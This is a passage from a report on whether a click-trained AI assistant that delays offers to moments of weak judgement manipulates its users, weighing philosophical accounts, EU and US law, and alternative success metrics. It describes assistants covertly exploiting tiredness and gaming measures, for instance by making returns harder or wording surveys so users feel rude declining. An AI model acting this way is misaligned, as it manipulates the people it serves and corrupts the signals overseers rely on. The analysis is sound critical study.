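- The held reminder: the user has asked to be reminded to renew a passport, and the assistant waits until a meeting ends.
- The held offer: at 10 a.m. the assistant finds the coat at 20% off for the week, but holds the news until 11 p.m. because this user clicks more then.
- The scheduled offer: the user has asked to hear about discounts at 11 p.m., and the assistant sends the same words about the same coat at that hour.

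The two offers are identical on the user's screen. They differ only in who chose the hour and for what reason.

### Four accounts of manipulation

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. It usually exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and they worry more when it targets a particular person. They considered a case close to the held offer, in which Uber sent its drivers messages about earnings goals to keep them on the road. They judged that this was not manipulative because drivers could see what the messages were for. But they would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages for when drivers were desperate, for instance when bills were due.

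The user who receives the held offer knows it is an offer, but not that the assistant had known about the discount for 13 hours and waited. The effect of the timing is therefore hidden from the user. The user may not notice that the assistant delayed the passport reminder either, but people expect a considerate helper to wait until a meeting ends, so the reason for that delay would not surprise the user.

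In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should fit the situation. On his account, manipulating people means trying to make their mental states fall short of such ideals. A discount offer held until the user is tired is hard to classify this way, because the message is accurate and the assistant did not cause the tiredness. It could still count as manipulation if a tired reader gives the discount more attention than it deserves and the sender is counting on that.

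Noggle's later definition, published in 2025, fits the case better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), he now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and he counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake. The same message could therefore manipulate a user who thinks "I shouldn't" and buys the coat anyway, but not one who checks their savings at 11 p.m. and is glad to buy it.

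In *Digital Market Manipulation*, the law professor Ryan Calo (2014) comes closest to describing the held offer. He asks how placing impulse items by the till differs from texting people an offer when they are at their most impulsive. He imagines a doughnut shop texting a dieter when the dieter's resistance is lowest. He also cites a marketing study that claimed women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to sell beauty products at such "prime vulnerability moments". He worries that companies can now find and exploit each customer's weaknesses automatically, but he wants regulators to step in only where the company's interests clearly diverge from the customer's. The held offer meets that test if the assistant's maker earns more when the user buys on impulse, while the flight alert does not, since both the maker and the passenger want the passenger to know.

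Calo drew partly on willpower research that larger replications have since cast doubt on. His argument doesn't depend on that research, because a company that tests enough hours on enough people can find out when a customer gives in without knowing why.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, wrote specifically about AI and offered four axes instead of a single definition:

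- incentives, meaning whether influencing people raises the reward a system gets in training
- intent, meaning whether the system reliably acts on those incentives
- covertness, meaning how far people are unaware of the way it tries to influence them
- harm, for instance whether a person would have been better off without the system's action

### Intent without a human mind

Training an assistant on clicks can lead it to delay an offer until users are tired, even if nobody planned this. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation must be intentional, so on a strict reading of their view, nobody has manipulated anyone.

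Carroll and colleagues define intent through what a system does. A system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Under one test they describe, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a system intended an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and estimated that the action was at least as good as any alternative. A scheduler rewarded for clicks meets this test for intent if it could send an offer at 10 a.m. but waits until 11 p.m. because it estimates that a click is more likely then.

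In this sense, the scheduler intends to get the click. The test doesn't show that it intends to catch the user in a weak state. A scheduler that holds the passport reminder until after a meeting, because people respond better then, would also pass. Passing shows that the timing is a learned pattern rather than an accident, but not whether the pattern is considerate or exploitative.

It is at least possible to check whether an assistant times its offers according to clicks. Kenton and others, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, describe agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. If a user starts clicking more in the mornings and the offers move to the morning, the timing depends on the clicks. If an algorithm tries 11 p.m. once at random and then drops it, Carroll and colleagues would regard that message as accidental, even if it did harm.

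A system has an incentive to control something if, in a diagram of what affects what, a path leads from the system's actions through that thing to its reward. Waiting until 11 p.m. changes whether the user clicks, and the click brings the reward, so the scheduler has an incentive to influence the click. But waiting does not make the user tired, so the scheduler is benefiting from tiredness it did not cause. That could change with a longer horizon, which gives a system more opportunities to manipulate. An assistant rewarded over several weeks might learn that late messages keep its user awake and so make the next evening's offer more effective, although nobody has shown this happening.

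Another approach is to look at the people who build the system. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do something and recklessness about the means. Michael Klenk similarly defines it as influence by someone who disregards whether their method gives the other person any real reasons. On either view, a company that sees clicks rise at 11 p.m. and keeps the schedule without checking whether customers regret their purchases could be manipulating them. This approach seems to fit click training best because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside a model, and it makes the people who can check for regret responsible for doing so.

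| Message | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Noggle | Calo | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight alert | No | No | No | Little covertness or harm |
| Held reminder | No, the user would expect the delay | No | No | Possible incentive and intent, but no harm |
| Held offer | Yes, if someone means to hide why it came late | Yes, if it is meant to work through a mistake | Yes, if the company profits from a weak moment | Incentive, intent and covertness; harm depends on regret |
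| Scheduled offer | No | No, unless the message misleads | Probably not | No covertness about the hour |

Any of the accounts could justify condemning the held offer, but only under conditions that a click log cannot confirm. If this user clicks more at 11 p.m. because the children are asleep and there is time to compare coats, the offer leads to no mistake and exploits no weakness, and the only remaining objection is that the delay was not disclosed.

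### Where the accounts disagree

Suppose the assistant adds a line to the held offer explaining that it waited because the user buys more often at night. The influence is no longer hidden, so Susser and colleagues could no longer call it manipulation. Noggle could still object because the user may buy against their better judgement, and Calo could object because the company profits when that happens. Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion if the user knowingly accepts the influence and coercion if the user knows but does not accept it, though "coercion" seems much too strong for a message the user can swipe away.

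Everyday examples suggest that manipulation doesn't have to be secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation that can sometimes backfire. What is hidden also matters. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective they don't know about. By that definition, an assistant that explained why it chose a particular hour could still be manipulating the user if it didn't disclose that its maker earns a commission.

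The accounts also disagree about influence that helps. Suppose an assistant learns that its user agrees to cancel unused subscriptions only when too tired to argue, and secretly waits until then to ask. For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum this is still manipulation, even if it may be justified. Under Calo's test, there is no reason to intervene, since the user saves money and the assistant's maker gains nothing at the user's expense. It would score low on the harm axis, unless bypassing someone's deliberation is itself a harm, which Carroll and colleagues leave open. Many philosophers take the middle position that manipulation is presumed wrong but good enough reasons can outweigh the wrong. On that view, it would still be better for the assistant to raise the subscriptions when its user is alert.

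In *Manipulation, Privacy, & Choice*, Martin (2022) goes further than any of these accounts, arguing that companies threaten people's autonomy merely by being in a position to manipulate them. This is a reason to limit what an assistant's maker knows about its users, but we can't use it to distinguish the held offer from the passport reminder, because the same assistant sends both.

### Salespeople and doctors choose their moments too

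A defender of the held offer can reply that every message has to arrive at some time. If 10 a.m. and 11 p.m. are both acceptable, it is hard to see how choosing between them could be wrong. Good salespeople wait until a customer is in the mood to buy, and good doctors until a patient is ready to hear a diagnosis.

The first half of this reply, that a message must arrive at some hour, does not justify picking an hour for its effect on the reader's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle changes to how options are presented, with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but a job candidate who in the crush shoves a rival out of the door to make him late for his interview can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

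The comparison with doctors is better, but it supports only some choices of timing. A doctor who waits until a patient has calmed down is choosing a moment when the patient can think more clearly. Few people would defend a doctor who waited until the patient was drowsy from medication before asking for consent to an operation. Holding the reminder is like waiting for the patient to calm down, but holding the offer is like waiting for the patient to become drowsy only if the late hour weakens the user's judgement.

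Salespeople are the harder comparison, because many do exploit weak moments and the law mostly lets them. Calo replies that salespeople learn only what a customer reveals in the shop and can change only some parts of the encounter. Advertising reached millions of people but could not adapt to each of them, while a digital seller can do both. That combination is a good reason for regulators to pay more attention, but it doesn't show that the single act is different. If it isn't wrong for one shop assistant to press a sale on one tired customer, doing it a million times does not obviously make it manipulative.

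A more convincing view is that there was always something wrong with choosing the moment, but it was too rare and too hard to prove to regulate. Lawmakers have already acted where the circumstances of a sale put pressure on the buyer. In the United States, people can cancel many door-to-door sales within three business days, and EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days. An assistant that brings up a coat at bedtime is more like a door-to-door seller than a shop, because the customer did not go looking for the coat.

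The reply therefore refutes the claim that choosing a moment is manipulative in itself, but not the narrower claim that it is manipulative to choose a moment because people judge badly then. In doubtful cases, a useful test is whether the sender would be comfortable telling the recipient the reason for the timing. A sender could comfortably say "your meeting has just ended", but not "you are worse at saying no at this hour".

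### The EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the conditions, all of which must be met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of "materially distorting" behaviour, which means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

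The word "purposefully" seems to exclude a schedule that nobody designed to exploit anyone. The European Commission took a broader view in its February 2025 guidelines. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the Commission accepts there that an AI system can itself use manipulative techniques, whether or not its makers meant it to. Timing learned from clicks could therefore fall under the ban. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

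Material distortion requires a link between the technique and the decision. In the invented example from the discussion of click rewards, 1,000 messages got 50 clicks when sent at a reflective moment and 90 when sent at a low-deliberation one. If the same 1,000 people received both, at least 40 of them clicked at the second moment but not at the first. A company or regulator could show this for the group without knowing who those people were. This would show that the timing changed what people did, but not that it impaired their ability to decide, because they might have clicked only because they had more time.

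The larger obstacle is the requirement of significant harm. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines in principle exclude from the ban AI applications that are not reasonably likely to cause such harm. Buying a coat that can be returned within 14 days is very unlikely to cause significant harm. But the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention harm that builds up over time, so a long run of regretted purchases might count. The ban more plausibly covers a late-night offer of a high-interest loan or a bet. The guidelines also allow "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions but explains the system's objectives and how it works. An assistant that never reveals how it picks its moments would be hard to defend on that basis.

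Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", according to Wiggin, another law firm. Being tired at 11 p.m. is not on that list. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* gives the example of AI systems that target people in low-income areas with advertisements for predatory financial products. An assistant that found overdue bills in a user's email and timed a loan offer around them could come close to this. The ban also requires material distortion and significant harm.

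Breaking either rule can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. No authority had taken enforcement action under the Act when the Future of Privacy Forum published *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which also notes that a practice the Act does not prohibit may still be unlawful under other rules.

### Platform and consumer law in the EU

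Article 25 of the Digital Services Act probably doesn't cover the held offer, although it doesn't require significant harm. It forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, and an assistant that writes privately to one person usually does neither. Article 25 also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, and consumer law typically covers a trader's offer to a consumer.

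The Commission has dealt with notifications under a different part of the Digital Services Act. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing push notifications, endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users' wellbeing and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. The finding is not final, and TikTok can contest it. The duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated, and they concern the risks of a whole service. They would not make a single held offer unlawful, but they could oblige a designated service to examine how it times messages in general.

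The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the EU law most likely to apply to the held offer. It bans commercial practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort consumers' economic behaviour, again without requiring significant harm. The Commission's 2021 guidance gives the example of a trader who detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and uses this to show emotional advertisements at a specific time. The held offer is a weaker case, since an adult's ordinary tiredness is less serious and the trader may know only that clicks go up.

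The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to fill gaps in consumer law, including those on addictive design and on personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so the Act does not yet apply to any assistant.

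### Unfairness and deception in the United States

The United States has no general law against manipulation, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the FTC policy statement that Calo quotes, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury to consumers, the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury, and consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.

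One regretted coat purchase is not a substantial injury, although the FTC accepts that a small harm to a large number of people can be. The third test is harder to meet, because users can ignore the message, return the coat or switch off notifications. The FTC could answer that people can't avoid an influence they don't know about, and that someone who finds the assistant useful shouldn't have to silence it altogether. Whether a court would agree is uncertain.

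A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. This is easier to prove if the company has said something false. For example, a company may mislead users if it promises that its assistant sends messages when they will be most useful, but trains the timing on clicks alone. Deception is harder to prove if the company promises nothing about timing, which gives lawyers a reason to keep descriptions of it vague.

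| Rule | Held offer | Other three messages |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Only if significant harm is likely | None |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Only if it also exploits age, disability or a social or economic situation | None |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Rarely, because most assistants are not platforms and consumer law covers most offers | None |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Possibly, if the timing exploits a weakness and changes what people buy | None |
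| US unfairness law | Possibly, if losses add up and users could not reasonably avoid them | None |
| US deception law | Yes, if the company misdescribes how it chooses the time | The scheduled offer, if the company promises the user's hour and ignores it |

Proving a violation may be a bigger problem than the wording of any of these rules. Carroll and colleagues note that most American laws on deceptive trading do not require intent, but courts still treat it as key evidence and have little precedent for finding it in an algorithm. They also cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who says courts usually ask how a reasonable person would react to an advertisement. That question is hard to apply to a message aimed at one person at a particular time of day. Companies that personalise this finely may produce so many versions that they cannot monitor them all or recover them later. To investigate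 the held offer, the text of the message would be less useful than a record of the hours when the assistant could have sent it and the model's estimate for each, and a company may not have kept either.

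## Which measures of success can replace the click?

A regulator may find no record of why an offer arrived at 11 p.m., but the company that trains the assistant can act earlier by changing how it measures success. It can replace clicks as the objective, the quantity the system is trained to maximise. It can also add a guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse while another improves. For example, a company might keep rewarding clicks but reject any change that leads more people to switch off notifications.

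Companies that send notifications or rank feeds have tried many alternatives to the click, mostly to keep users longer. Those trials show what each measure captures, but not how it would work for an assistant that sends a few varied messages a day.

### Sending less and waiting longer

Facebook stopped sending some users its less relevant notifications for an experiment that ran more than a year. At first these users spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year they spent more, as Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026). Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, so Facebook would probably have rejected the change after an ordinary test.

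Seeing such a reversal takes a holdout, a randomly chosen group that a company leaves out of a change for a long time:

lasting effect = outcome with the change − outcome in the holdout, both measured months later

A company can also measure the combined effect of many changes over the longer term by withholding them all from one group of users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes such a group at Facebook, whose members get none of the changes the company tests.

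Reversals seem to be rare. Sigerson's team held a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, and most did not see reversals as a common problem. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and at Netflix's rate about 500 of those decisions would change with a longer test. The experts also named exceptions, including changes to how a platform judges quality or relevance, and gave Facebook's notification filter as one example. Timing trained on clicks may be another exception, if messages sent in moments of weakness reduce trust later.

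A system can't easily game a holdout, but a year is too long to wait for feedback when training a model. The product may also change in the meantime, or the company may retire it, as OpenAI is doing with Pulse. Facebook measured time spent, so its result shows that restraint can benefit the company, but not that users were better off.

### Pinterest's weekly budget

Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, used to let people who clicked more get emails more often. Zhao, in *Notification Volume Optimization @ Pinterest*, describes a simple alternative that, like LinkedIn's rule, gives less credit for visits that would have happened anyway:

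value of a message = (1 − chance of a visit without it) × chance of a click

Suppose a regular user has a 90% chance of visiting anyway and a 10% chance of clicking. Under the formula, a message to them is worth 0.01. For an occasional user with a 40% chance of visiting and a 6% chance of clicking, it is worth 0.036. For someone who has almost stopped using the app, with chances of 2% and 1%, it is worth about 0.01 again. So the formula favours occasional users, although Pinterest found that it undervalued messages to very active users.

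In 2018, Pinterest described a system that sets a weekly number of messages for each person. To train it, the company randomly assigned people different weekly maximums and recorded who unsubscribed. Yan, in *Push Notifications*, explains why the model had to learn from the assigned maximum, not the number of messages sent. People who unsubscribe early receive few messages, so the raw log would make low volumes look dangerous. For each possible volume, the system then estimates:

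expected activity = chance of unsubscribing × activity afterwards + chance of staying × activity of those who stay

Suppose that with three messages a week, 1% of people unsubscribe and the rest are active on 3 days a week. With four messages, 4% unsubscribe and the rest are active on 3.05 days. If people who unsubscribe are active on only 1 day a week, the fourth message lowers average activity from 2.98 to 2.97 days, even though it makes those who stay slightly more active.

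With this system, Pinterest sent 6% to 24% fewer messages, while click rates rose by 11% to 31% and measures of site use rose by 1% to 3%. It sent fewer emails to the most active users and more to occasional users. This is efficient for the company but, as at Douyin, some of the people it brings back may have deliberately cut down their use.

A budget also counts all messages the same. Pinterest applied it only to recommendations and exempted messages that people should always get, such as those from friends. An assistant would likewise have to exempt flight alerts. A smaller budget also doesn't stop an assistant from targeting weak moments if it still picks messages by predicted clicks. If it can send two suggestions a week instead of ten, it will choose the two moments when the user is most likely to tap.

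A penalty for repetition also reduces volume. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes lowering the scores of notifications that would make the selection too repetitive in content, author or type. With this penalty, Instagram sent significantly fewer notifications a day, and people clicked a larger share of them. An assistant whose messages already vary would gain less from the penalty.

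### When Twitter sent fewer notifications

Twitter's results were less encouraging than Facebook's or Pinterest's. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, tested several new filters for 33 days against Twitter's usual one, which sent a notification only if the predicted chance of an open passed a threshold. The new filters also considered how many notifications in a row the person had opened or ignored. They held back weak notifications because people who ignore several in a row may learn to ignore the next.

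| System | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Mild filter | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| Stronger filter | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
| Strongest filter, higher daily limit | −12.7% | +14.7% | −0.22% |

The mild filter improved both the open rate and daily use. The two stronger filters raised the open rate further, but fewer people used Twitter each day. A company that judged the filters by open rate alone would have chosen one of the stronger ones.

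Twitter counts anyone who opens a notification as active that day, so its number of daily users partly measures how many people open notifications. The stronger filters seem to have left the total number of opens almost unchanged, based on multiplying the notifications sent by the share opened. The opens may have come from fewer people, or some people may have lost a reminder that used to bring them to the app later, but neither would show that users were worse off.

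Twitter's results don't necessarily contradict Facebook's, since use of Facebook also fell at first. Twitter's test may have ended before use could recover, but the loss could also have grown. According to Sigerson and colleagues, changes to how social media rank content take about a month to reach half of their long-term effect on daily use.

Twitter's guardrail metric was the share of people who left notifications on. This share did not change significantly in any group, even when Twitter sent 25% more notifications, because few people change the setting. People who find an assistant useful may be even less willing to silence it, so a low opt-out rate would be weak evidence that its timing is harmless.

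### What people learn to ignore

Google developed a way to measure slow changes in behaviour by studying "ad blindness", in which people learn to overlook advertisements. Comparing people who see many ads with people who see few doesn't work, because the number of ads also affects clicks directly, which can hide a small change in habits. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions.

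The first option is to show two groups different ads for several months and then show both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in their clicks must come from what they learned earlier. The drawback is that the company gets no results until the experiment ends.

The second solution gives results along the way. Each day, Google also shows the new ads to a fresh group who normally see the old ones, and compares them with people who have seen the new ads all along:

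learned change = click rate of long-term viewers − click rate of that day's newcomers

If newcomers click on 10% of the new ads and long-term viewers on 9%, the long-term viewers have become about a tenth less willing to click. Google found that such changes levelled off fairly smoothly. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) also reports that the changes depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before. Google then halved the number of ads in mobile search over two years, which helped its business.

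The same design could test whether click-trained timing reduces people's trust. For three months, one group would get messages at times chosen by a click model and another at neutral times, and then both would get them at neutral times. If the first group then ignored more messages than the second, it would have learned to distrust them. People can also learn to click more, which Google calls "ad sightedness" and attributes to good ads. But with an assistant, this method would not show whether people clicked more because they trusted it more or because it had trained them to tap without thinking.

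An assistant also sends far fewer messages than a search engine shows ads, so the groups would have to be large. Google measured these changes only for whole groups, and the method can't identify individual users who have learned to tap by reflex.

### Scoring the message itself

A quality score rates an item without considering who sees it, for example by how informative or sensational it is. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and found good evidence that using such scores can bring people back over the long term. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Facebook removed some of its quality scores, including one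 for clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

A more recent trial compared three social media feeds (Northwestern University, 2026). One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one put the newest posts first, and one reduced the influence of extreme users. The third feed ranked very frequent posters lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive posts more likely. The trial ran for two months and included about 20 million posts and weekly surveys. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

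Quality scores could penalise an assistant for leaving out the return policy or inventing urgency. But they can't detect bad timing, because the same offer gets the same score at 10 a.m. and 11 p.m.

### Asking people what they wanted

Surveys can show where people's clicks differ from what they say they want.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the difference on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown first and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

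The tweets Twitter picked expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets it picked. When the researchers instead ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, the tweets expressed less anger and hostility but possibly included more content that people already agreed with, so stated preferences may have biases of their own.

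To use such answers in training, a company asks about a small random sample of items and trains a model to predict the answers for the rest. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already did this. One of them reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that correlation, the model would pick the item a person rated higher in about 56% of pairs. When Facebook used predictions of whether political posts were "worth your time", views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

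Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. People answer differently when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world, and on five-point scales most of them choose 4 or 5. A company could therefore keep testing questions until it found one that made its product look good. A prediction of what people want may also depend on the clicks it is meant to improve on. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* explains that Facebook estimates whether someone wants a notification partly from how many of that type they have clicked before.

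Asking users questions suits an assistant better than a feed, because an assistant already talks with its users and needs to ask only occasionally. If it sends five messages a day and asks about one in 50, each user gets about three questions a month. To judge the timing of a message, it is more useful to ask people a day or a week later whether they are still glad they acted than to ask whether they liked the message. A system separate from the assistant should choose which messages to ask about. Otherwise the assistant could learn to ask only after it has been especially helpful, or to word the question so that users feel rude saying no.

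Broad questions about satisfaction or wellbeing are much less useful, because a company could track the answers carefully and still miss serious harm to a small group. According to Cunningham's team, changes to ranking typically shift such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a shift of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people in each group. If bad timing harmed 2% of users by half a standard deviation each, the average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations, and a test would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect it.

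People's later actions can supplement their answers. An assistant that books and buys things can record when its user returns a coat, cancels a subscription or asks it to undo something. Counting these reversals as failures in training would capture some regret that clicks don't. But many people keep things they regret buying, and an assistant could improve its score by making returns harder.

### Why people come back

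Return visits seem to be a better objective than clicks because people should eventually stop using something that wastes their time. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, turned this idea into a model. In the model, each visit raises the chance of another in two ways. One comes from impulse and fades quickly, and the other comes from usefulness and fades slowly:

rate of visits now = usual rate + sum over past visits of (a₁ × b₁ × e^(−b₁t) + a₂ × b₂ × e^(−b₂t))

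Here t is the time since each past visit. Each visit leads on average to a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through usefulness. The impulse effect fades at rate b₁, which is larger than b₂, the rate for the usefulness effect.

Suppose an entertaining visit leads to an average of 0.5 further visits through impulse, and this effect halves every six hours. A useful visit also leads to an average of 0.5 further visits, but its effect halves every ten days. Within one day, the entertaining visit has led to about 0.47 returns and the useful one to about 0.03. After the first week, the entertaining visit leads to almost no more returns, while the useful one leads to about 0.31 more. A company that counted only returns within a day would therefore mistakenly reward the entertaining visit over the useful one.

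Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a platform can separate the two effects using only records of what people saw and when they visited. So far they have tested the method only on artificial data. They also chose not to model long-term addictive behaviour, so their model would count a lasting habit of visiting as a sign of usefulness, even if the visits did the person no good.

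In practice, people seem to return partly out of habit. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for four weeks. Their wellbeing rose, and they still used Facebook much less after the experiment ended. If they had been returning only because Facebook was useful, a month away should not have changed their use so much. Some may have found better ways to spend their time, but habit probably explains part of the drop.

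Dependence can also bring people back. A user who has let an assistant handle all their bills for a year may return because they no longer know which ones are due, whether they are glad to have handed over the job or feel trapped. Users may even visit less often when an assistant does its job well.

Return visits are also easy to game. One expert at the workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues described a company that finds people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the company then notifies everyone every seven days, more people will be active on day seven, but that may no longer predict whether they will be active on day 60. Proactive assistants constantly have this problem because their own messages bring people back.

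A company could instead count visits only in randomly chosen weeks when the assistant stays silent. That would remove the direct effect of its messages, but the assistant could still learn to end the preceding week by hinting at something interesting to come, as the companion apps did when they said they had "one more thing" to say. Subscription renewals are harder to influence with a single message, but they come only about once a month and don't show which messages the user valued.

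### Comparing help with no help

Another approach is to ask whether a message makes the user better off than silence would. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed in 1999 that software should weigh the expected benefit of stepping in against the cost of interrupting. In a simplified form, the rule is:

interrupt if chance that the help is wanted × benefit > cost of interrupting

Suppose a reminder is worth 10 points if the user wants it, and interrupting the user subtracts 1 point. The assistant should then send the reminder if there is more than a 10% chance that the user wants it. During a meeting, when interrupting subtracts 6 points, the chance must be more than 60%. The formula can also discourage messages at moments when the user is easily tempted, if the benefit takes later regret into account. But someone has to supply the numbers, and a company that estimated the benefit from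 clicks would still be measuring success by clicks.

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, avoid having to set a cost for too much advice. In their model, a person makes a series of decisions, some familiar and some not. Without help, the person always gets the familiar ones right but only 30% of the unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always correct, but it helps only when the person is paying attention to it. Attention, measured from 0 to 1, changes as follows:

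- after unnecessary advice: new attention = attention × 0.7
- after advice that prevents a mistake, or after any mistake: new attention = attention + 0.3 × (1 − attention)

After five pieces of unnecessary advice, the person's attention falls from 1 to 0.17. If an unfamiliar decision comes next, they have a 42% chance of getting it right with the assistant's advice, compared with 100% at full attention. This gives the assistant a reason to stay quiet when the person can manage alone.

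In a simulation of 100 decisions, the person got 91% right with an assistant that planned ahead in this way, 85% with one that always gave advice, and 77% with one that never did. In other simulations, where people made mistakes on 20% or 30% of familiar decisions, the best plan was to advise every time.

Attention would also be a bad objective. In the model, silence never lowers attention and each mistake the person makes raises it, so an assistant rewarded only for attention would do best by never helping and letting people fail. Steyvers and Mayer avoid this by rewarding correct decisions.

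The model was tested only in simulations. It assumes that people's abilities never change, so it can't detect an assistant that makes its users less able to cope alone. It also needs a right answer, which exists for a missed bill but usually not for a coat. LinkedIn's rule already makes a cruder comparison of this kind. Meta (2022) reported that when Instagram switched from predicted clicks to a similar approach, it sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. But Instagram was still measuring engagement, and an assistant would need to measure a benefit to the user.

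### The measures compared

Asking users later about a random sample of an assistant's messages comes closest to measuring regret. A long holdout experiment can then show whether acting on their answers has lasting effects. The judgements in the last column are inferences from research on notifications, feeds and ads, or from simulations.

| Measure | Evidence | Would it work for assistants? |
|---|---|---|
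| Long holdout | Facebook's filter lowered time spent at first and raised it after a year (Sigerson and colleagues) | Yes, as a check; too slow for training |
| Weekly budget | 6–24% fewer messages and 1–3% more use at Pinterest (Yan); stronger filters lowered daily use at Twitter (O'Brien and colleagues) | Partly; limits suggestions but not their timing |
| Opt-outs | No significant change at Twitter in 33 days (O'Brien and colleagues) | Weakly; few people change the setting |
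| Learned change in clicks | Led Google to halve mobile search ads (Hohnhold and colleagues) | Yes for lost trust, but it can mistake habit for trust |
| Quality score | Long-term gains at YouTube and Facebook (Cunningham and colleagues) | Yes for wording, no for timing |
| Questions about single messages | Predictions correlate at about 0.2 with answers (Cunningham and colleagues) | Yes, if asked later and about a random sample |
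| General wellbeing | Ranking changes usually move it by less than 0.05 standard deviations (Cunningham and colleagues) | No for routine decisions; misses harm to small groups |
| Returns and cancellations | No trial in this research | Promising for purchases, but misses much regret |
| Return visits | Theory and artificial data (Agarwal and colleagues); habit also brings people back (Allcott and colleagues) | Only alongside other measures |
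| Benefit compared with no help | 91% correct decisions, against 85% with constant advice, in a simulation (Steyvers and Mayer) | Yes for tasks with a clear right answer; hard for purchases |

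## Which limits and user controls on messages carry over to assistants?

Even if a company changes its measure of success, a model still chooses when to send messages. A limit restricts that choice. If an assistant may not send offers after 9 p.m., it can't hold the coat discount until 11 p.m., even if the model predicts more clicks then. Nearly all the evidence on such limits comes from ordinary phone notifications, but Google has also studied an AI teammate that messages people first.

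### Delivering messages in batches

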